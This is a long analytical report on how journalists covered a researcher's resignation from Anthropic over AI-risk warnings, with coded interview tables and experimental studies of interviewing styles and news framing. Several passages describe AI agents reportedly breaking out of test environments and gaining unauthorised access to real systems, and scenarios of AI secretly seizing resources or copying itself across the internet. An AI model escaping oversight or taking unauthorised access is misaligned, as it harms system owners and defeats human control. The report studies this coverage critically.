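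Cooper was more adversarial, but his target was the AI companies. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he questioned whether their calls for regulation were "lip service", and Coxon defended the people he had just left. Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, a transcript excerpt from a broadcast clip, includes more of his answer, which clearly explains why people might build something they fear. Coxon said these people are "compelled to race towards building a deadly technology". He said they would love an international body that let them go at a reasonable pace, but they race because they don't trust their rivals to be careful.

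TMZ described AI companies as "begging to be regulated", but Coxon's own words were about "these people". Employees can sincerely want regulation while their employer lobbies against it, so the natural next question is what the companies have asked lawmakers for.

Kelly conducted Coxon's first long interview and asked him about politics as well as extinction. According to her programme's summary, he responded to allegations of a political motive and to questions about a connection with Senator Bernie Sanders's AI legislation. These are fair questions to ask someone campaigning for government action, and they probably mattered to Kelly's largely conservative audience.

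Other outlets gave more prominence to the danger. *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026) introduced Coxon to NPR's listeners as someone who had resigned in protest. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, covered the WIRED interview for the trade press under a headline about "crunch time for humanity". The summary of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". But he had told Axios the same week that "the word doom is kind of silly", so editors could choose either an alarming quote or a restrained one.

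His explanation to Cooper was more careful than those headlines. He said that today's AI does not threaten civilisation, but that the speed of its improvement worried him. The Daily Wire (2026) reproduced a clip in which he said he finds the use of AI to make itself more intelligent "most scary".

PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) tied Bennett's interview with Coxon to OpenAI's announcement that it had found six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Bennett could ask about this new evidence, while interviewers eight days earlier, on 9 September, had to ask mainly about a post.

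### How NPR and PBS questioned reporters about him

On 9 September, two public broadcasters also ran interviews about Coxon in which Coxon did not take part. In NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, Sacha Pfeiffer questioned her colleague Huo Jingnan, a format called a "two-way". In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Bennett questioned Ramkumar.

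The table lists every turn in which the host invited an answer, except greetings and sign-offs. It shortens or paraphrases the longer turns. A follow-up counts as pressing if the host returned to something in the previous answer and asked how it would work or whether it was realistic.

| Host and turn | What the host said | Subject | Form | Pressed the last answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer 1 | "Tell us more about what Jacob Coxon said this week" | The news itself | Open | No |
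| Pfeiffer 2 | We have heard such warnings for years. "What is different now, would you say?" | Evidence | Open | No |
| Pfeiffer 3 | If we take this seriously, "how could such a scenario come to pass?" | Scenario | Open | Yes |
| Pfeiffer 4 | What do people like Coxon want done? | Remedy | Open | No |
| Pfeiffer 5 | "How likely is it governments will step in and create guardrails?" | Remedy | Question of degree | Yes |
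| Bennett 1 | "Why did this one break through in the way that it did?" | Public reaction | Open | No |
| Bennett 2 | Other AI researchers backed him up | Colleagues' support | Statement | No |
| Bennett 3 | What more did he say about his decision, and what does it mean about Anthropic? | His reasons | Open, two questions at once | No |
| Bennett 4 | They mean a "theoretical chain of events", not a killer chatbot, "right?" | Scenario | Yes/no | No |
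| Bennett 5 | Some people suggest that those who raise alarms serve their own interests | Motive | Statement | No |
| Bennett 6 | Regulating too aggressively stifles innovation and competition, and there is China | Remedy | Statement | No |

The counts are as follows.

| | Pfeiffer, NPR | Bennett, PBS |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5 | 6 |
| Open questions | 4 | 2 |
| Yes/no questions and questions of degree | 1 | 1 |
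| Statements | 0 | 3 |
| Adversarial towards the guest | 0 | 0 |
| Put a critic's argument against the warnings or the remedy | 0 | 2 |
| Pressed the last answer | 2 | 0 |

The coding is this report's own, and eleven turns is a very small sample. Some of the choices are debatable, and a coder who counted only outright challenges as pressing would give Pfeiffer zero. Neither host had much reason to be adversarial, because neither guest was responsible for anything Coxon or the companies had done.

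Pfeiffer's questions were plain but well ordered. She asked what had changed, how the disaster would happen, what would prevent it, and whether anyone would do that. Huo described the disaster in steps. Companies use AI to improve AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and it may go so fast that safety work can't keep up. People then lose the ability to make sure the systems share human goals. The systems develop goals of their own, secretly seize resources and wipe out humanity "because we are in the way". Huo made clear that this had not happened yet. In a recorded clip, Daniel Kokotajlo added that such a loss becomes permanent if people have already trusted AI with enough control over things like factories and weapons.

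A listener could now identify which step they doubted. Secretly seizing resources is probably the weakest step, since a data centre or a factory has owners who would notice if someone else started using it. Pfeiffer went straight on to remedies, so Huo never had to explain how the seizure would stay secret.

Bennett's phrasing clearly affected the replies. Ramkumar began by agreeing with all three statements and the yes/no question, three times with some version of "one hundred percent". He agreed that colleagues had backed Coxon's warning, and just as readily that people suspect the motives behind such warnings. He then added some substance. On motive, he cited David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, who accuses companies like Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that they use alarm to get rules that suit them. He also gave the counterargument that Coxon had left the company.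 But a guest who starts by agreeing has little reason to look for flaws in the statement.

At least one of Bennett's statements needed correcting. He attributed the "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, although Ramkumar had told him a minute earlier that it came from one of Anthropic's top scientists, who had said *more* than 10%. Ramkumar replied that Bennett was "100 percent right" and went on to the scenario. He also said that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", although Coxon still held OpenAI equity. Neither error changes the argument much, but both make the evidence look neater than it was.

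Bennett attributed the suspicion about motive to "people who suggest" it, which is how interviewers usually stay neutral. But he introduced the claim that regulation slows innovation with "we should make clear", as if it were settled. How much a rule would slow innovation depends on the rule, and nobody had proposed one in the interview.

Both hosts left several obvious questions unasked. They didn't ask what Coxon had personally seen at Anthropic that broke a rule or a promise, what AI scientists who disagree with him would reply, or how he justified spending three years helping to build the technology. A question about those years would have treated him as accountable for his own work, and the accounts of his interviews from Axios, TMZ and Kelly's programme don't mention one either. The hosts also didn't ask about Anthropic's own incident. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both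 announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon was working at Anthropic at the time, yet Huo described only OpenAI's escapes.

NPR disclosed that Anthropic supports it financially and that neither company had answered its requests for comment. Listeners need both facts to judge a report on a resignation from one of those companies.

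### Did Coxon say what people should do?

Forlini (2026), a reporter who takes the danger seriously, made the sharpest complaint about his message. She wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published in *Fortune*, that he had failed to answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her that in a group chat, and she could find no answer in the researcher's post. He named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no new law, and he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning. She expected his message to cause more anxiety than change.

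Her complaint is only partly right about remedies. The article on Kelly's website reports that Coxon's posts raised the possibility of a temporary ban on further capability advances if companies and governments couldn't agree to slow down. Coxon told Cooper that an international body could set a reasonable pace. The two reporters gave similar accounts on 9 September. Huo said that people like Coxon wanted governments to make the companies slow down, perhaps through something like an arms control treaty between the United States and China. Ramkumar described a globally coordinated slowdown and called it a long shot. Both reporters were partly describing a group ("people like Coxon" or "Coxon and co."), so some of these details may not be Coxon's own views.

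These remedies are for governments, and they are vague. Neither reporter said who would check that China or a private laboratory had slowed down, or what level of capability would trigger the slowdown. Forlini acknowledges that Coxon did make a specific request of AI researchers, urging them to call for different conditions before they start training a system whose mind they don't understand.

Her friend still has no answer, because neither Pfeiffer nor Bennett asked what a listener could do and neither guest volunteered anything. Forlini notes that other people on social media were telling the public to call their legislators. This suggestion isn't very original, but it was usable because senators were already drafting bills, and a host could have got it by asking one question.

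Forlini's complaint about proof is stronger. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Headlines at Axios and on Kelly's website nevertheless called him a whistleblower, which leads readers to expect hidden wrongdoing. Coxon's own answer to Axios supports Krietzberg. Someone who has not seen Anthropic compromise safety can still reasonably fear that it will, even without leaked emails. But "neither company is acting responsibly" is an accusation about the present. He might reply that racing towards such a system without a plan for controlling it is irresponsible even if nobody has skipped a safety step. An interviewer should have asked him to reconcile the two statements.

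The demand for documents also overlooks evidence that was already public. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant team, had said that the company had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. A reporter can ask Anthropic's chief executive about that specific admission without a leak.

Forlini doesn't think Coxon did more harm than good. She suggests that by saying so little, he may have made it easier for other researchers to speak, because they don't have to feel they must bring proof.

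### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg thinks hostility to data centres and an availability cascade may both explain Coxon's reach. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in May 2023, but by September 2026 roughly seven in ten Americans opposed one near their home. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. People worried about electricity bills had a new reason to distrust the companies responsible.

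Public anger alone doesn't seem to explain how widely a post spreads. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, just as opinion was turning, yet his post drew far fewer views than Jan Leike's had in 2024, when there was almost no opposition to data centres. Leike was better known, and the view counts cover different periods, so the comparison doesn't rule out public anger as an explanation.

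An availability cascade depends on people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When many people repeat a striking claim, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it, even if nobody adds any evidence.

Lichtenberg also describes the related information cascade, in which people copy others for a sensible reason. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or empty, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right two times out of three. The first two people share it, so everyone can infer that their hunches favoured it. The third person has a hunch that it is empty. She counts two hunches for and one against, so the odds are still two to one that the warning is sound, and she shares it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and shares it whatever their own hunch, so a thousand shares may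 rest on the judgement of two people.

Parts of the September coverage look like a cascade. Pfeiffer repeated Coxon's line about the end of the decade immediately after Huo quoted it, and called it "jaw-dropping". She also shortened "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" to "It could kill us all". The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Neither Pfeiffer nor Crow had new information about AI. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had their own knowledge of the work, so their support was worth more than a celebrity's. But they worked at the same company and had probably read many of the same arguments, so their support shouldn't count as three independent checks.

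Lichtenberg's two explanations leave out most of what the reporters closest to the story noticed. Ramkumar credited the severity of the claims, the fact that Coxon was quitting, and the summer's hacking incidents. Forlini also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The hacking explains why Sharma's warning reached so few people better than data centres do, because he resigned five months before the escapes became news. The escapes are also a better reason to pay attention than electricity bills, because they are evidence about AI itself.

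One post can't show how much each cause contributed. If anger about data centres was the main cause, the post should have spread fastest where people were fighting over a local project, and X's records could in principle show whether it did.

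## Does challenging a guest inform the audience better than letting the guest talk?

The best reason to ask open questions is that arguments about AI danger usually have several steps, and a first-time listener needs to hear them all before an objection makes much sense. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an episode of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's foreign-policy podcast, Jon Bateman asked Nate Soares for "the basic case" that a superintelligent AI would try to kill everyone, then let him talk.

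Soares began by arguing, as he also did to Spencer Greenberg, that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Developers don't understand the resulting systems, he said, so a system can end up with drives nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system would compete with people for them. He compared this to builders destroying ants' homes to put up a skyscraper, even though they don't hate ants.

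A host could have interrupted at the first step of the argument to object that researchers do understand some of what happens inside these systems. The objection would have been fair, but listeners wouldn't yet have known how the rest of the argument depended on that step.

The case for adversarial questions is that they can expose problems few viewers know enough about AI, or about the guest, to notice. A fluent guest can hurry past a weak step in his argument, answer an easier question than the one the host asked, or leave out that he owns shares in the company under discussion. A prepared interviewer can stop him at the weak step, ask the question again and mention the shares.

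Researchers have tested parts of both cases in experiments. Most of this evidence comes from politics, and the rest from subjects such as economics, climate and film reviews. None of the experiments described here used an interview about AI, so applying their results to AI requires judgement.

### What viewers make of a combative host

In *The Correspondent, the Comic, and the Combatant*, Vraga, Edgerly and colleagues (2012) hired actors to record three versions of a four-minute talk show about climate policy. The host, the two experts and the facts stayed the same, but the host's style changed. He asked for information and clarified the answers as a "correspondent", made jokes at the guests' expense as a "comic", and attacked their positions as a "combatant", with lines such as "So, you want these corporations you call incompetent to help solve the problem." Each of 477 American students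 watched one version and rated it on eleven-point scales.

| Average rating | Correspondent | Comic | Combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's aggression | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Host's credibility | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Programme's credibility | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| How informative it was | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The combatant also lowered the students' trust in the news media generally, and he didn't make the programme significantly more entertaining. These results seem to count against adversarial interviewing, especially as the students found him only moderately aggressive. But they rated how informative the show felt, and nobody tested what they had learned. Every version also contained the same facts, so the study could show the harm done by an unpleasant interviewer but not the main benefit of a challenge, which is that the guest may reveal something he would otherwise have kept back.

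A host can disagree with a guest without being rude. *The New Videomalaise* (Mutz and Reeves, 2005) reports three laboratory experiments on televised political argument, in which incivility reduced people's trust in politics but disagreement alone did not. In later experiments, reported in *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition*, Diana Mutz found that watching political arguments made people more aware of the other side's reasons. Viewers remembered the arguments best when the exchange was rude and the camera was close, but the rudeness and close-ups also made opposing views seem less legitimate. If AI interviews work the same way, a shouting match about extinction might help viewers remember the warning but make them more likely to dismiss the person who gave it.

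An interviewer's facial expression can affect how viewers judge a guest. Tikochinski and Babad (2022), in *Perceived Epistemic Authority (Source Credibility) of a TV Interviewer*, showed 105 students in Israel a silent video of a political interview. The interviewer looked friendly in one version and hostile in the other, while the clips of the "politician", who was actually a geology professor, were identical. The interviewer's manner affected how students saw the guest only if they considered the interviewer an effective leader. A respected anchor who looks amused while a scientist talks about extinction may therefore weaken her case without arguing against it.

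Open hostility can also help the guest. The University of Georgia's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) describes three experiments by David Clementson and Wenqing Zhao. When an interviewer from a politically opposed outlet accused a politician of deceptively dodging a question, the politician's supporters trusted him more. In the experiment with a Democrat on Fox News, viewers from both parties trusted the guest more when they thought the interviewer was more hostile. The head of an AI company has admirers rather than a party, and many viewers already distrust the media, so calling him evasive may win him sympathy. It is probably better to let viewers see the evasion for themselves.

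### Whether listeners notice a dodged question

Viewers are bad at noticing without help that a speaker has dodged a question. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 adults a clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others. Afterwards, the viewers had to identify from four options the question he had been asked.

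| What the moderator asked about | What viewers had to do or could see | Picked the right question |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | No special instructions | 88% |
| Illegal drugs | No special instructions | 39% |
| Illegal drugs | Consider how much they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Illegal drugs | Check whether the speakers answered the question | 69% |
| Illegal drugs | Question stayed on the screen | 88% |

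The last row comes from a separate experiment with 288 people, in which recall without the text was again 39%. Even that figure may overstate how many viewers remembered the question, because someone with no idea had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. If everyone who had forgotten guessed evenly among the options, only about 19% remembered, since 19% plus a quarter of the other 81% makes 39%. The guesses weren't even, though, because many viewers picked health care after his answer convinced them that this was the question.

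A dodge works only if the subject of the answer is fairly close to the subject of the question. In an experiment with 243 people, Rogers and Norton had a speaker give an answer about health care to a question about the War on Terror. 70% of listeners recalled the question correctly, and listeners liked and trusted him less. When he gave the same answer to a question about drugs, they liked and trusted him almost as much as if he hadn't dodged. In another experiment, with 275 people, viewers preferred a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question to one who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s.

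This kind of dodge is easy in interviews about AI. Suppose a host asks a chief executive whether he would stop training a model that failed its safety tests, and he replies by saying how many people at the company work on safety. Both the question and the reply are about AI safety, so many viewers would probably accept the reply as an answer. A broadcaster could keep the question on screen, but it should show the full wording. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" may make dodging easier, and "AI safety" would be just as vague. On radio, the host can repeat the question. Rogers and Norton didn't test repetition, but it also reminds the audience what the question was, and the host doesn't have to accuse the guest of lying.

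The "um" result also suggests that an honest scientist who hesitates because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is may come across worse than a guest who confidently talks about something else.

### Two experts, one on each side

An interviewer can book an opponent to challenge a guest instead of doing it herself, but this risks false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, recruited 402 Americans online and showed each one a statement about economics and a table of how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. The last column below gives the chance, calculated from the votes, that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion.

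| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules on car fuel economy | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

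For the first two statements, people who read the paired comments saw much less agreement among the economists than people who had only the table. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments had this effect even though everyone could see the exact votes and Koehler had explained how he picked the comments. For the last two statements, the comments made little difference.

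Koehler suggests several reasons. People may forget that the dissenter was chosen because he dissents. Hearing one expert on each side may also make them think experts are more evenly divided than they are, or the disagreement may make the question seem uncertain. He had found a similar but modest effect in three earlier studies with film reviews. The effect was largest when people had to rate each review extract, which forced them to read it, so a lively television debate might have a stronger effect than a written comment.

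Later work on climate coverage reached a similar conclusion. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. But people gave climate deniers less weight after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agree, according to the university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement may reduce the distortion without removing it.

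Researchers are divided about the chance of human extinction from AI, which makes the question more like the minimum wage than the carbon tax. A debate between a worried researcher and an unworried one therefore isn't false balance in the usual sense, but it can still mislead. If one guest thinks extinction is nearly certain and the other thinks the idea is absurd, the audience doesn't hear from the many researchers in between. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5% or 10%.

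Bateman interviewed only one guest, Soares, but still described the range of opinion. He told listeners that much of the field agreed with Soares that the threat could be real and fairly near, but that only a minority thought the problem was unsolvable at present and research had to stop. Then he asked Soares what the others were missing. Soares replied that many of them would welcome a stop but didn't believe one was possible. He said nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. The audience learned where Soares stood among his colleagues, and Soares had a chance to dispute Bateman's description.

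The best-known formal debate on AI danger was the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them, because the Munk rules reward the side that gains votes.

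The votes are weak evidence of what anyone learned. A net shift of three points could mean that 3% of people changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% the other. The motion also didn't specify the size of the threat, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both vote yes. A better test would be to have people explain, before and after the debate, the strongest argument on the side they oppose.

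### Sam Altman over lunch and on camera

Accountability interviews are meant for guests like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Why do journalists go easy on Sam Altman?*, a September 2025 opinion piece in The Spectator, argues that he seldom gets one. Its example is a lunch at Altman's farm in California with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*. Khalaf described him seasoning carrots and chopping garlic. The piece criticizes her for not challenging his high opinion of himself and his company, and for never asking about students cheating with ChatGPT, the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI or the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets.

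One lunch interview isn't enough evidence that journalists in general go easy on Altman. Khalaf did raise the use of other people's intellectual property and the possibility of human extinction. The piece doesn't connect the Israeli army's systems to OpenAI, so a question about them would have needed more groundwork. The complaint about the lawsuits is stronger. Khalaf disclosed that her own newspaper had licensed its articles to OpenAI. *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI over its use of articles, so the obvious question was why the company paid some publishers and fought others in court.

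A gentle interview can also raise the audience's opinion of the guest. In *How Talk Show Interviews Affect Evaluations of Political Candidates*, Boukes and Boomgaarden found in two experiments that the friendly style of talk shows improved viewers' opinion of the politicians on them. A newspaper lunch is a different format, but a reader could well finish the article liking the cook without learning much about his company.

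*OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Altman* (2026), an Everything-PR article for public-relations staff, describes an interview with Altman that *Vanity Fair* published on 5 October 2026. The magazine's editorial director, Mark Guiducci, brought up the journalist Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter had died after confiding in a chatbot based on ChatGPT. He asked whether chat logs could help researchers understand how people in crisis reach decisions, and so improve policy and therapy.

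An OpenAI publicist interrupted from behind the camera to say two minutes remained, and asked to move on to the company's future. Altman said he could stay a little longer. He called the question one of the hardest facing anyone who builds this technology, said experts were unsure what to do, and doubted that OpenAI should give researchers users' private conversations without their consent. OpenAI later said that the interview was running long and that it had asked to schedule more time after Altman addressed the subject.

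Guiducci's question concerned a painful subject but wasn't especially adversarial. Guiducci asked about research, and didn't accuse OpenAI of anything or ask Altman to justify how his product had behaved. Altman's point about privacy was reasonable, but an obvious follow-up was whether OpenAI would share the logs if a living user, or the family of a dead one, agreed. Another natural question was what the company had changed since Reiley wrote about her daughter in August 2025.

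After the interruption, *The Washington Times*, Mediaite, HuffPost and IBTimes all put the publicist in their headlines instead of Altman's answer, according to Everything-PR. Viewers got a rare and useful look at how a powerful guest's staff try to manage an interview. But anyone who read only the headlines learned little about what chatbot companies owe people in distress.

### One objection followed through

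Bateman had no publicist to contend with, and he challenged Soares's argument without attacking Soares. Soares had compared superintelligent AI with early humans, who started with almost no tools and ended up making nuclear weapons. Bateman replied that our ancestors had no smarter creature watching them with "its finger on the big red button", whereas an AI would have people watching it. He asked how the AI would get past them.

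Soares conceded that this "definitely gives you more of a chance", but said that people would have only one shot at getting it right. When Soares mentioned "aligning" an AI, Bateman paused to define alignment for the audience as keeping the AI true to human values and "subservient to our goals". Soares objected to "subservient", saying he wanted AI systems that try to do good things, not ones that want to do harm while people twist their arms. Listeners needed that correction, because anyone who thought alignment meant tighter control over an AI would have misunderstood what Soares thinks is difficult.

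Bateman then returned to the "one shot" argument. He described the ordinary view that people could watch the AI as it grew, look for warning signs and shut it down at any point, and asked Soares why this was wrong. Soares answered that researchers can learn from a failure inside the laboratory and try again, but that a clever enough system that got out would copy itself across the internet and take control of the world's resources. He said that AI systems had already appeared to attempt escapes in laboratory tests, though he admitted they might have been playing a role.

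Bateman's next objection was the most useful. He asked whether an AI that had escaped and was hacking, making money and influencing people wouldn't be like a criminal gang or a terrorist group, which police and intelligence agencies already know how to fight. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control. This narrowed the "one shot" claim to AIs above some level of ability, since people can fail and try again with less capable ones. OpenAI's agents that escaped in 2026 were below that level, since the company was able to investigate the escape afterwards.

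Soares gave two reasons why people would still be in trouble: a very capable system might work out how to design dangerous biological material, and people are careless. Years ago, he said, critics assured him that nobody would ever let an AI onto the internet, and then companies connected their systems as soon as they could. That example suggests that people won't take precautions, but it doesn't answer Bateman's question about why the police and the intelligence agencies would fail.

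Bateman didn't press this, and he helped Soares along by talking about engineered diseases himself. He also didn't connect it to Soares's point, near the start, that nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie or whether AI has any. If so, people can't tell whether they could recover from their next failure. That might be a reason to stop early, as Soares wants, or to doubt his confidence in predicting disaster. A listener who had followed the exchange this far could at least see what the disagreement was about.

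Bateman challenged Soares more sharply on his remedy, an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, which is close to Bateman's own field. Soares's book accepts war as a last resort against a country that breaks the treaty, so Bateman asked what would happen if that country had nuclear weapons. Soares said that good diplomacy should prevent a war, and that sabotage could come before any strike, as with Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If all of that failed, he said, countries should be clear that they consider superintelligence at least as bad as nuclear destruction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Bateman later pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed the programme and that Israel and the United States had since attacked Iran. Listeners learned how much risk Soares would accept to enforce the treaty, which they wouldn't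 have learned from a general question like "What should be done?"

### Long podcasts with little challenge

False claims can go unchallenged even in a long interview. In December 2024, the BBC World Service published an investigation of *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular British podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Its reporters examined 15 episodes about health and found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that contradicted extensive scientific evidence. One was that a ketogenic diet could treat cancer in place of proven treatments. Bartlett did little to challenge such claims. Flight Studio, his production company, replied that the programme offered guests freedom of expression and researched them thoroughly.

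The reply has some merit, because a host who broadcasts a view doesn't necessarily endorse it, and listeners may want to hear from people outside the mainstream. But a host can research a guest without checking what the guest says. Someone with cancer who hears an hour of confident advice can't tell which parts a specialist would reject.

Bartlett has also given long interviews to AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Roman Yampolskiy. The BBC's count doesn't apply to those episodes, because trials can show whether a diet treats cancer but no comparable test can settle a forecast of extinction. A host can still check the factual claims that support a forecast, though even Bateman didn't challenge Soares when he said he thought 49% of the field saw a more than 10% chance that AI "just kills us all". The AI Impacts survey's questions about extinction also covered permanent disempowerment,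 so some of those researchers may have expected people to survive. Many experts would still count as worried after that correction, but a listener would have had to look up the survey to make it.

### When each style fits

The experiments don't support hostility for its own sake, and the Bateman interview suggests that a good objection can draw out more than an open question alone. How hard an interviewer should push depends first on the guest's power. Altman has staff to protect him, practice at answering questions and many other ways to reach the public. He also makes decisions that affect people who can't question him. An interviewer should ask him to justify a documented decision, and repeat the question if he answers a different one. A junior researcher or a bereaved parent has none of those advantages. The interviewer still has to check what they say, but can do much of that before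 the broadcast.

A host should decide when to start challenging a guest based on what the audience already knows. If most listeners have never heard why an AI might seek resources, the guest needs a few uninterrupted minutes to explain it before the first objection. Policy specialists who have heard the argument many times would learn more if the host went straight to the step they dispute.

How much a host can challenge a guest depends on how long the interview is. In a four-minute television slot, she can't explain an unfamiliar danger, test the claim and question the guest's motives. She might have time to discuss one way the danger could arise and one objection with a scientist, or to ask a company chief about one decision and follow up once. If he doesn't answer, she should tell viewers. A podcast host with an hour or more can cover the whole argument and several objections to it, so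 lack of time doesn't excuse leaving the guest unchallenged.

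## How are everyday AI harms reported, and does talk of catastrophe push them out?

Most news about damage from AI concerned everyday harm, at least until late 2024, when the largest count ends. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and obtained the text of 42,853. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

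| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
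| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers could read. The share for catastrophic harm as a whole would be somewhat larger, because they counted instructions for biological weapons under content safety instead.

When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with 1,060 they had assigned by hand, about 15% were plainly wrong. They reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Given these errors, the gap between existential and societal risk is large enough to trust, but the gap between existential risk and content safety is too small. The method also counts a passing mention the same as a front-page investigation, so it can't show which stories people noticed.

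### The same category, different victims

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compared six countries over the same period, using 12,385 articles that mentioned negative effects. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with this study's seven categories, on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 in the global study. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse was most common in Australian coverage (38.6%) and least common in American coverage (31.1%).

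The researchers also sorted American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Kind of harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but often about different victims, so two readers could agree that AI discrimination is a serious problem while thinking of different cases. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant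 when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

In the global sample, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 0.7% for right-wing outlets.

Harm from people's dealings with AI systems, such as unsafe reliance on a chatbot, had the lowest share in the six-country study, at about 8% of articles in the average country. Both studies' samples end in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Dozens of similar lawsuits have followed, so the share is probably higher now. The two studies have the same authors and used the same news database, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

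### More articles, and more vague warnings

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share that used the language of danger, such as "warn", "risk" or "harm", rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which works out to an increase from about 50 such articles a month to about 380.

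Two coders then read 400 sentences from the danger coverage. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in roughly a third of the sentences published before the launch and about two-thirds of those published after it. In the rest of the pre-launch sentences, AI was often neutral or even a protection. Specific everyday dangers such as fraud and cheating in exams accounted for much of the increase. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. When an article mentions "the dangers of AI" without explanation, readers can't tell whether it means scams or human extinction.

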